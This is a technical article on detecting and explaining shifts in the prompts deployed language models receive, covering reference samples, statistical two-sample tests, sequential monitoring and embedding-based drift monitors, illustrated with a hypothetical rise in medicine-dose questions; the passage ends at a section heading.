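# Detecting and explaining shifts in the inputs deployed language models receive

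## What input shift is and what it is measured against

Input shift is a difference between the prompts a deployed language model receives and the prompts its operator compares them with. A language model is a program that answers or continues text, and a prompt is the text it is given. Developers train and test a model on one collection of prompts. After release, other people write the prompts, and the mix changes as users arrive, leave and find new tasks. The earlier test results then become weaker evidence of how the model performs on the prompts it now receives.

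The operator is whoever runs the deployed model, either the laboratory that trained it or a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Live traffic is the inputs that users and their software send to the model. The reference sample is the set of inputs that the operator compares live traffic against. Engineers often call input shift "drift".

The inputs to Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, shifted clearly in 2024. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September and labelled the purpose of each. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The paper also followed 11,905 users, whose habits barely changed. The mix changed mainly because later arrivals used the chatbot differently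 from early ones, so a model can receive a new distribution of prompts even when few of its existing users change how they use it.

Those labels came from an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or labels texts in place of a person. It can label hundreds of thousands of conversations, far more than a team of readers could, but its mistakes affect every percentage computed from its labels.

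Companies rarely publish their logs, so researchers rely heavily on one public collection, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in exchange for consent to publish the conversations. The dataset holds 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. Each is labelled with a time and a country, so researchers can compare months or regions. Its users are unusual, though. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble Bing Copilot's heaviest users, and that a later, larger release contains large bursts of prompts built from identical templates, a pattern more typical of software than of conversation.

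### P, Q and the difficulty of comparing texts

P(x) is the probability that a prompt drawn at random from the reference source is x, and Q(x) is the same probability for live traffic. Input shift means that P(x) and Q(x) differ for at least some prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses this notation for a narrower case, where P describes the prompts on which developers fine-tuned a model to follow instructions and Q describes the prompts that arrive after release.

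An operator cannot observe P or Q directly and must infer them from samples of prompts (Seegmiller and Preum took 1,000 from each). Long prompts seldom recur word for word, so counting how often each exact text appears in the two samples reveals almost nothing, and the operator has to compare summaries instead.

A simple way to summarize a collection of prompts is to measure the share that falls in a slice, a subset whose members have a describable property in common, such as questions about medicine doses. Slices can be broad or narrow, and one prompt can belong to several. Slice shares are easy to understand, but someone must first think of the slice. Embeddings don't require this. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The embeddings of a collection of prompts form a cloud of points, and a change of subject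 or style tends to move or stretch the cloud. These changes are harder to interpret than slice shares because the hundreds of coordinates in an embedding have no names.

### Changes in the prompts, in the standard and in the model

Let y be a good answer to the prompt x. The reference distribution factors into two parts, P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y given x), where P(y given x) describes which answers count as good for x. Live traffic has the corresponding parts Q(x) and Q(y given x), and either can change without the other.

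In classical machine learning, y is the label for an input x. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The test images look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while P(y given x) stays fixed, and reserves "semantic shift" for a change in P(y given x), whether or not the inputs also change. A chatbot's prompt can have many good answers, so for chatbots P(y given x) is best read as the standard a competent reviewer would apply.

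Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a link to a general assistant on its website. Questions about doses become more common, but the right answers to them don't change. Only the distribution of inputs changes, from P(x) before the link was added to Q(x) afterward.

The correct answer to a question can change even when users keep asking the same thing. If a drug regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, last month's correct reply to a question about dosage is now dangerous. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) mentions a failure that can arise this way, in which a model returns outdated regulatory information because the index of documents it draws on is stale. An acceptable answer can also become unacceptable when a company revises its rules for how its models should behave, such as those OpenAI publishes as the Model Spec.

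The model can also change while the prompts and the standard stay the same. In WildChat, the rate of toxic messages in April and May 2023 was higher among the chatbot's replies than among the users' turns. After June the rate for replies dropped sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update to its models. A company that rents a model may get no notice of such an update. Bajaj therefore lists a provider's silent update separately from a drift in inputs, although both can lead to complaints that the answers have got worse.

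Only the change from P(x) to Q(x) is directly visible in the prompts. An operator who compares prompts and finds no difference still doesn't know whether the regulator changed the dose or the provider changed the model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds document retrieval, tools, the feedback loop with users and the refusal policy to the list of places where a deployed system can drift. Xie proposes tracking scores for the system's behaviour over time, such as how often people correct its answers.

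The terminology in this area is unsettled. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes how Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried in 2012 to group covariate shift, concept drift and a third type under the name "dataset shift". New terms kept appearing afterwards. A reader who sees "drift" in a product manual has to check which kind of change the word refers to.

### What an input now contains

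The prompt in the pharmacy example was a typed question, but many inputs today are longer and have several authors. According to its reference manual, OpenAI's programming interface accepts either a single piece of text or a list of up to 131,072 items, including text, images, audio and the model's own earlier replies. Each message has a role, and instructions in the developer or system role take precedence over the user's. The system prompt is a standing instruction of this kind, which the company writes and the user usually does not see. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) counts the system prompt, the whole preceding exchange and the user's own words as parts of the prompt.

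Software agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, also give the model search results, file contents, error messages, and prompts that the agent writes itself. *State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. It describes a move from single text exchanges toward multi-step work with tools.

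The operator must therefore decide what counts as the input, x. If x is everything the model receives, a one-line edit to the system prompt changes every input in live traffic and may set off an alarm even though users' requests have not changed. If x is only the user's latest message, the same edit leaves x unchanged but changes what counts as a good reply. For example, once the system prompt of a children's tutor forbids medical advice, a question about doses calls for a different reply. The definition of x thus determines whether the edit shifts P(x) or P(y given x). A model update can also change the inputs if it makes replies longer, because earlier replies are part of the history sent with the user's next message. An operator who stores the system prompt, user message, files, tool results and earlier replies separately can tell these cases apart.

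It also matters whether inputs or tasks are counted. An agent may call the model fifty times to finish one task, which adds fifty inputs, while a person who asks one question adds one. With 100 such agent tasks and 10,000 typed questions, agents account for a third of the inputs but about 1% of the tasks. The fifty inputs from one task also resemble one another, so they carry less information than fifty prompts from fifty people.

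### Choosing the reference sample

A laboratory that trained its own model can compare live traffic with its training prompts. In practice these are the fine-tuning prompts, since most earlier training text does not consist of requests. A difference points to requests that the model has had little direct practice with. Microsoft's guidance on monitoring datasets treats drift from the training data as a proxy for lost accuracy. That is too strong for a general assistant, which may answer well on a subject that its fine-tuning prompts barely touch and badly on one that they cover at length. Drift from the training prompts is a good reason to test the model's accuracy, but the test is still needed.

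A company that builds on someone else's model rarely has those prompts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It finds that developers often do not know how people use their model unless the deploying company tracks this and shares it, while outsiders cannot see the model's data and components. A company without the prompts has to measure shift against its own test set or its past traffic.

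Comparing live traffic with a test set shows where the test results no longer cover actual use. If 1% of the test prompts concern medicine doses, the overall score barely reflects how well the assistant handles them, and this matters more as users ask more such questions. Test sets often differ from traffic by design, because testers add rare, hard and hostile prompts. Live traffic will then differ from the test set on the first day, so the operator needs to record that initial difference and watch for changes in it.

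Past traffic is the better reference for detecting that use has changed and roughly when. Comparing against it cannot show whether the model ever handled people's requests well. If an assistant has mishandled questions about medication doses since launch, and those questions remain a steady share of traffic, the operator will find no shift and may wrongly assume the assistant is working well.

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives the two comparisons different names. "Training-serving skew" is a departure from the training data, and "inference drift" is a change in production data over time, which operators can monitor when the training data is unavailable. Google built the product for tabular models, whose inputs are rows of numbers and categories. The drift signals in Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* are also for tabular data, and its separate signal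 for generative AI scores answers for qualities such as relevance and fluency without using a reference sample. These standard tools give chatbot operators little help in measuring input shift, and Rao and colleagues list establishing baselines among the field's open gaps.

An operator who uses past traffic as the reference must also choose which dates to include. Microsoft advises against overlap between the reference period and the live one, and describes a weekly comparison that leaves out the weekend. If weekends were included, the inputs to a product that office workers use on weekdays and students use on Sundays could appear to shift every Monday.

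Choosing between a fixed reference and one that rolls forward is harder. Suppose the share of dose questions rises by a tenth of a percentage point every week. An operator who compares each week with the one before sees only negligible changes, even as the share grows from 1% to 3% over twenty weeks. Comparison with a fixed reference shows the full two-point rise. But a fixed reference becomes outdated, and eventually nearly every comparison with it shows some difference. It is therefore sensible to keep one of each.

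A public dataset may be a poor reference for a new company with no traffic of its own, because the dataset's users may differ from the company's. Hicke and Tomlinson report how far the purposes of WildChat conversations differed from those of Bing Copilot conversations, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.34 for Copilot's lightest users and 0.26 for its heaviest. A company that used WildChat as its reference would largely be measuring the difference between WildChat's users and its own, and could mistake that difference for a change over time.

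### An example: medicine doses and code

Consider a general assistant whose operator holds 10,000 reference prompts and 10,000 prompts from this week. The figures are hypothetical.

| Slice | Reference sample (P) | This week (Q) | Change in percentage points | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicine doses | 100 (1%) | 300 (3%) | +2 | 3.00 |
| Prompts containing code | 2,000 (20%) | 2,100 (21%) | +1 | 1.05 |

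The growth in dose questions matters for safety because a wrong dose can injure someone, and if the reference sample doubles as the test set, only 100 of its prompts are about doses. For an assistant that receives a million prompts a day, the rise means 20,000 more dose questions daily. The growth in code prompts hardly matters, because code already made up a fifth of the reference prompts and the new ones are similar. Yet the raw counts are not far apart, at 200 extra dose questions and 100 extra code prompts, and 97% of this week's prompts have nothing to do with doses. A method that gives every difference equal weight can therefore easily obscure the growth in dose questions.

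The operator wants to know whether anything changed, what changed, and whether to act on it. A single number for the distance between the samples may establish that they differ without showing that the difference involves medicine. The sentence "questions about medicine doses have tripled" describes what changed. Whether to act depends on facts that neither sample contains, such as how often the assistant gets doses wrong, how much harm follows and what a remedy would cost. Practitioners have no settled procedure for making this decision. A participant in the NIST workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

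## Statistical tests for a change between two batches of prompts

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Here the samples are a set of reference prompts, drawn from a distribution P, and a batch of live traffic, drawn from Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual four steps. The operator first picks a significance level α, commonly 0.05. The test then computes a statistic, a single number that tends to be larger the more the samples differ. Next it computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if P = Q. If the p-value is below α, the test raises an alarm.

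If nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm with probability at most α. Its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a change. The operator chooses α directly, but power depends on the size of the change, the number of prompts and the test used.

### Tests on one measured property

The cheapest tests reduce each prompt to a single number or category. For a number such as prompt length, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For every length z, the operator computes F_P(z), the share of reference prompts no longer than z, and F_Q(z), the same share for live traffic. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

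D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

With 10,000 prompts in each batch and α = 0.05, the test flags a change when D exceeds about 0.019. Suppose 60% of the reference prompts have at most 50 words, but only 57% of this week's do. Then D is at least 0.03, so the test flags a change. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which suits prompt lengths, since a pasted document can be a thousand times longer than a typical question.

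For a category such as language, the operator uses a chi-square test. The inputs are two rows of counts, one per sample. From the row and column totals the operator works out the count E that each cell would hold if both samples had the same mix, and compares it with the observed count O:

X² = sum over all cells of (O − E)² / E

Suppose the reference sample has 7,000 English prompts, 1,000 Spanish and 2,000 in other languages, while this week's sample has 6,800, 1,150 and 2,050. The expected counts for each sample are 6,900, 1,075 and 2,025, and X² is about 14.0. This exceeds 5.99, the threshold for three categories at α = 0.05, so the test flags a change. Spanish contributes three-quarters of the total. An advantage of testing a named property, such as language, is that the result includes at least a partial explanation of the change.

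Operators usually track many properties, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing α by the number of tests, but it doesn't help detect changes that no single property reveals. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that tests run one feature at a time miss drift that affects only correlations. For example, long prompts might once have been code and short ones medical questions. If the two swap lengths, the distribution of lengths and the share of each subject can both stay exactly the same.

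### Sample size and effect size

For a slice there are only two categories, in or out, and the chi-square test is equivalent to a z-test on the difference between two shares. With n prompts a side, observed shares p and q, and their average r, the statistic is

z = (q − p) / √(2r(1 − r)/n)

The test flags a change at α = 0.05 when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The two changes in the medicine example give very different z values at different sample sizes.

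| Prompts per side | z for dose questions (1% to 3%) | z for code (20% to 21%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 17.5 |

With 10,000 prompts in each batch, the test happens to give the result an operator would want, strongly flagging the change in prompts about doses and not flagging the change in prompts about code. With a million in each batch, the trivial change in code prompts scores 17.5, well above what the dangerous change scored at 10,000. The change in code prompts is no more important than before. The larger sample only removes the doubt that their share changed. Two real weeks of traffic are never drawn from exactly the same distribution, so a large enough sample will set off an alarm almost every week.

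Testing fewer prompts is a poor way to avoid alarms about trivial changes, because the test can then miss large ones. With 500 prompts in each batch, a tripling of dose questions gives expected counts of 5 and 15, and z is only just over the threshold. Random variation would make the test miss this tripling nearly four times in ten. If the operator tracks 100 slices and applies the Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises to about 3.5 and the test will usually miss the change.

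It is better to keep all the data and report the change in percentage points with a confidence interval. With 10,000 prompts in each batch, the rise in dose questions is 2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 2.4). With a million in each, the rise in code is 1 point (0.9 to 1.1). The operator can decide in advance how large a change would matter for each slice, perhaps half a point for doses and five points for code, and act only when the whole interval is above that threshold. With 500 prompts in each batch, the interval for doses runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, which includes the half-point threshold, so the operator should collect more prompts. Ranking alarms by z or p-value will often put them in the wrong order, because both depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the change.

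### Maximum mean discrepancy

The tests so far require someone to choose which property to compare. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares whole distributions, usually of embeddings. Any function that assigns a number to each input has a mean over each of the two samples. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference between these two means across a chosen class of smooth functions. The class must be broad enough that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical (P = Q), but restricted enough that a finite sample gives a good estimate.

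In practice nobody searches through the functions, because a kernel does the work. A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. With x and x′ drawn independently from P, and y and y′ from Q,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over such draws. The formula adds the average similarity within the old prompts to that within the new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity across the two groups. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. To estimate it from samples, the operator averages k over all pairs within each sample, leaving out the pairing of a prompt with itself, and over all pairs across the samples.

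The estimate is never exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold, which is usually set with a permutation test. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) gives the procedure. The operator pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits the pool into two groups of the original sizes and computes MMD² again. Shuffling removes any real difference between old and new prompts, so the new value reflects chance alone. After 999 shuffles there are 1,000 values, including the original. At α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm if the original value exceeds the 50th largest. According to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024), this keeps the false alarm rate at or below α for any sample size, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every ordering of the pooled prompts is equally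 likely.

The test takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts a side it needs about 200 million similarities, and with a million a side about two trillion. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the sample size, but it needs more data. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) removes the shuffling and runs hundreds of times faster, with power lower by a factor of about √2.

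Dilution is a more serious drawback for safety. Suppose the share of dose questions rises from 1% to 3% from one week to the next, and the kinds of prompts within each group don't change. Then MMD² between the two weeks is only 0.02², or 0.0004, times the MMD² between dose questions and all other prompts, so the measured difference is small even if dose questions are very distinctive. The z-test on the named slice avoids this dilution, but someone must have thought to track dose questions.

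### Training a classifier to tell old prompts from new

The classifier two-sample test, described by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, checks whether a classifier can tell the two batches apart. The operator labels every reference prompt 0 and every live prompt 1, shuffles them together and splits the pool into a training part and a held-out part. The operator then trains a classifier on the training part to predict the label and uses its accuracy on the held-out part as the test statistic. If both batches come from the same distribution (P = Q), the accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out prompts. The operator flags a change if the accuracy is too high for chance to explain.

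With 10,000 held-out prompts, the standard deviation of the classifier's accuracy is half a percentage point, so at α = 0.05 the test detects a change when accuracy exceeds roughly 50.8%. Accuracy is also an easily interpreted effect size. An accuracy of 51% means that old and new prompts are nearly indistinguishable, whatever the p-value, and 90% means that most of the traffic has changed. Reading the prompts that the classifier most confidently labels as new gives the operator a first idea of what changed.

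Dilution affects this test too. If only the dose share has changed, the best possible rule labels dose questions "new" and everything else "old". That rule gets 3% of the new prompts and 99% of the old ones right, an average of 51%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power, the chance of an alarm with 10,000 held-out prompts is about 64%, even if the classifier has found this rule. The direct test on the dose share, with 10,000 prompts in each batch, would almost never miss the change. An operator should therefore run direct tests on every slice known to be dangerous, and use MMD or a classifier for changes nobody anticipated.

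### How the tests have performed

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early systematic comparison on images. They altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), in known ways, such as by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. They compared several ways of condensing an image before testing, and varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of test images (10 to 10,000).

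In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method overall used a classifier already trained to name what each image shows. They ran a KS test on each of its output probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction, and detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% and 67% at the same sample sizes. They were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. Small or partial shifts were much harder to detect. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the tests on single dimensions detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. The dose example changes an even smaller share, a fiftieth of the traffic.

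They also found a shift that nobody had introduced deliberately. The official MNIST training and test sets, supposedly a random split, differ in how people wrote the digit 6, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not reduce the digit classifier's accuracy, so even a p-value this small does not show that a shift matters.

These results apply only partly to chatbots. A general assistant has no fixed list of answers whose probabilities an operator could test, and Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applied KS and MMD to text with known amounts of drift, and both tests detected it at every level. But when there was no drift, one set-up still gave an MMD p-value of 0.00 and KS p-values that averaged 0.05. A sound test's p-values average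 about 0.5 when there is no drift, so that set-up probably made both tests raise false alarms too often. An operator can easily check for this by repeatedly splitting the reference sample in two at random and counting how often the whole pipeline raises an alarm.

Newer tests use the structure of language directly. In *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a small language model on part of both collections, measure how well it predicts each remaining document, and compare the two collections' averages. They repeat the split ten times and combine the p-values. On news articles from different sections, such as sport and business, a cautious version of the test detected the difference in 80% to 99% of trials with 100 articles a side, and in every trial with 500. With 100 articles, MMD detected it in 25% to 71% of trials and a classifier test in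 10% to 23%. The gap is partly due to weak baselines. The classifier was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on simple word vectors, and MMD never gave a false alarm with 500 articles, which suggests its threshold was too strict. Comparing averages can also miss a change in which one subject replaces another that is equally predictable.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour in the pooled sample. The test deliberately treats the two samples differently, which suits a large reference set and a small new batch, and it has an exact formula for the mean and variance the count would have by chance. Its text experiments covered machine-written passages and hallucinations (false statements by a model). Neither team measured how well its test detects a change in a small fraction of live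 prompts, which is what a chatbot operator most needs to know.

### Monitoring every day

Each of these tests assumes a single comparison, made at a time fixed in advance. An operator who runs a test every day at α = 0.05 can expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the days were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be 79%. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever changes.

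CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum" and dating from 1954, handles the problem by accumulating evidence across days. Suppose an operator samples 1,000 prompts a day, expects 10 dose questions and wants to catch a rise to 15. Each day the operator adds that day's count to a running total, subtracts 12.5 (the midpoint), and resets the total to zero if it falls below:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + count − 12.5)

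On a normal day the total falls by 2.5 on average, so it stays near zero. After the rise it grows by 2.5 a day. If the alarm threshold is 10, the alarm typically sounds four or five days after the rise. A threshold of 20 roughly doubles that delay but makes false alarms dozens of times rarer.

Other methods remain valid however often the operator looks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes e-processes, measures of evidence that allow continuous monitoring and stopping at any moment for any reason. An e-process works like a bet against the null hypothesis. The stake starts at 1. Each dose question multiplies it by 3 (3% over 1%), and each other prompt multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. As long as the true share is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches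 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the share is 3% from the start, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 230 prompts.

A simple bet of this kind can be slow to detect a change that comes late. The stake shrinks before the change, so after 10,000 prompts without a change, it would take about 7,000 prompts at the higher share to return to 1. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that a standard method's delay can be proportional to the time before the change. They instead start a new bet at every moment and combine the bets, which cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350 in their simulations. CUSUM's reset to zero has a similar effect. Their method also ranks each observation against earlier ones, so the operator doesn't need to know the 1% baseline in advance.

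A monitoring team can state its tolerance for false alarms as a limit on the probability of ever raising one, or as an average run length, which is the mean time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The average run length better suits a service that runs for years and can tolerate an occasional wasted investigation, but even when the average is long, an early false alarm can still be fairly likely.

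Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly each new observation separates the new distribution from the old. For an operator who watches just the dose share and accepts one false alarm per 100 million prompts, the delay is roughly 1,400 prompts. Accepting 100 times as many false alarms would shorten it by only about 350 prompts. The delay for the change in code is about 60,000 prompts. At a million prompts a day, either alarm would sound within two hours. Detection delay is therefore a minor problem for a large service compared with deciding which alarms deserve attention.

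*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared such methods on simulated streams of an LLM judge's scores, to detect changes in the judge. A z-test repeated at every observation raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanging streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A carefully calibrated Page-Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% but caught a subtle change of judge in only 8% and 40% of runs. An e-process raised false alarms in 3% and caught the change in 97% and 83%. These were scores on a fixed set of answers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about prompts, but the repeated z-test would fail on any data because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

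Li also found that a monitor pooling all topics never detected a mild fall in quality within one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Separate monitors are practical for prompts too. With 100 slices, the Bonferroni correction raises the betting threshold from 20 to 2,000, but the typical wait in the dose example grows only from about 230 prompts to 580.

### Cycles, launches and repeated customers

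Real traffic violates the assumptions behind these guarantees. Xie notes that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models because prompts arrive over time and users adapt to earlier replies. The weekly cycle is the simplest violation, and an operator can control for it by comparing each Sunday with earlier Sundays instead of the whole reference week.

A product launch is a real and lasting change whose cause the operator already knows. When the pharmacy chain puts its link to the assistant online, the operator learns little from an alarm about dose questions, and every later comparison with the old reference will raise the same alarm. The operator should record the launch date, measure the size of the change and start a new reference period alongside the old one, so that the expected alarm does not hide an unexpected one.

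Repeated prompts from one customer distort these tests the most. Suppose the 200 extra dose questions all came from a single pharmacy's script. The z of 10 is calculated as if they were independent, but they reflect one decision by one customer, who may stop tomorrow. If each side's 10,000 prompts come from 200 customers who each send the same prompt 50 times, each side has only 200 independent observations, and the correct z for the dose change is about 1.4. Permutation tests that shuffle individual prompts have the same problem. The operator can instead shuffle whole customers, keeping each customer's prompts together, or keep only one prompt per customer. The assistant still has to answer all 200 questions safely, so the operator should report the raw share of traffic alongside the number of customers behind it.

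## Monitoring prompts through embeddings

An embedding monitor compares the vectors of live prompts with those of the reference sample and reports the difference as a single number, usually once a day. Maximum mean discrepancy and classifier tests can run on the same vectors, but many monitoring tools use simpler summaries.

The operator runs an embedding model over the reference prompts once, then runs the same model over each day's prompts and measures the difference between the two sets of vectors. Randomly splitting the reference sample, which can expose false alarms in a statistical test, also shows how large this difference gets by chance and so helps the operator choose an alert threshold.

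An embedding model computes a vector for each token, and these must be reduced to one vector for the whole prompt. One option is to keep only the last token's vector, which in a model that reads from left to right is the only one that depends on the whole text. Another is to average all the vectors (mean pooling). *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in each. A score based on last-token vectors did not detect random tokens that replaced the opening of a text. Averaging reduces that problem but discards information about how the token vectors are spread out. Chatbot users often type a request and then paste a long document after it, so a monitor that uses last-token vectors could miss a change in what they ask for.

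### The distance between averages

The monitor that takes the least compute measures the distance between the average of the reference vectors and the average of the day's vectors. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-checking tools, lists Euclidean, Manhattan, Chebyshev and cosine versions, all with user-set thresholds.

This distance grows when many prompts move in the same direction, as when a service gains a large group of customers from one industry, but movements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a coding assistant gains equal numbers of beginners and experts and loses intermediate programmers. If the vectors for intermediate questions lie midway between those for beginner and expert questions, the average stays the same even though the audience has split into two groups.

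Cosine similarity is particularly insensitive because the vectors from one model tend to share a large constant component. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that the average vector for Wikipedia sentences in the model multilingual-e5-large-instruct had a length of about 0.85, while a single embedding usually has length 1. The averages for English and for ten languages together had a cosine similarity of 0.973, so a service that went from English alone to an even mix of ten languages might see its score fall by less than 0.03. Euclidean distance works better, since subtracting one average from the other removes the shared component. However, it is still subject to dilution, as is maximum mean discrepancy. When dose questions rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, the average moves by only 2% of the distance between a typical dose question and a typical other prompt.

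### Counting prompts per cluster

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that keeps more detail. It groups the reference vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that each vector lies close to one of them. The vectors nearest to a given centre form a cluster. The operator then fixes the centres, assigns each live prompt to its nearest centre, and compares each cluster's share of live prompts with its share of the reference vectors.

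In the coding example, the beginner and expert clusters would both grow and the intermediate cluster would shrink, so the changes would no longer cancel out. Changes within a cluster still cancel out, so if dose questions replace other health questions in the same cluster, its share stays constant. A subject missing from the reference sample has no cluster centre of its own, so the monitor adds its prompts to the nearest existing cluster.

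The usual way to compare the two sets of shares is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let P be the reference shares, Q the live shares and M their average. In the form given by Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, the distance is

JS(P, Q) = √( [½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)] / ln 2 )

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) over all clusters. The result is 0 for identical shares and 1 when no cluster contains prompts from both samples. Some tools report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the same quantity without the square root. The choice matters for alerts, because a distance of 0.1 is a divergence of only 0.01.

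Suppose one cluster held exactly the dose questions and a second held everything else. P is then (0.01, 0.99), Q is (0.03, 0.97) and M is (0.02, 0.98). The two KL terms are 0.0031 and 0.0022. Half their sum is 0.0027, dividing by ln 2 gives 0.0038, and the square root is 0.062. The share of dose questions, the most dangerous inputs, has tripled, but the distance is only 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula weights each cluster's change by the cluster's size, so even a large proportional change in a small cluster adds little.

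| Cluster | Reference share | This week | JS distance (this cluster against the rest) | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the dose questions | 1% | 3% | 0.062 | 3.00 |
| All health questions, including doses | 10% | 11.8% | 0.025 | 1.18 |
| Code, as in the example | 20% | 21% | 0.011 | 1.05 |
| Code, with faster growth | 20% | 26% | 0.061 | 1.30 |

An operator cannot distinguish a tripling of dose questions from a six-point rise in code using the distance alone, but can using the ratio of each cluster's shares in the two samples. With 10,000 prompts in each sample, the ratio for the dose cluster is 3.0, with a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 3.8. An alarm set to trigger when the lower end exceeds 1.5 would therefore flag the dose cluster but neither of the code rows. The interval matters most for tiny clusters. One that grows from 5 prompts to 15 has also tripled, but its interval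 runs from about 1.1 to 8.3.

Ratios help only if the dose questions have their own cluster, which k-means does not guarantee. With ten clusters, they would probably be grouped with other health questions, where their growth produces a ratio of only 1.18. Using 100 clusters makes a separate cluster more likely, but it also increases the Jensen-Shannon distance expected by chance. For two samples of 10,000 prompts from the same source, that distance is typically about 0.018 with ten clusters and 0.06 with 100, and the latter is as large as the whole effect of the extra dose questions. An operator who uses many clusters should therefore compare the overall distance with its chance level and watch the ratios separately.

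Levit and colleagues at Microsoft also found raw distances hard to interpret. They randomly reassign the live shares to categories many times, divide the actual distance by the average distance across these reassignments, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means identical shares, and they label scores of two-thirds or more "good". The two-cluster dose example scores 0.87 by this formula. That is reasonable for their purpose of checking whether a test set broadly resembles production traffic, but it would falsely reassure an operator worried about doses.

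### The 2023 comparison of embeddings

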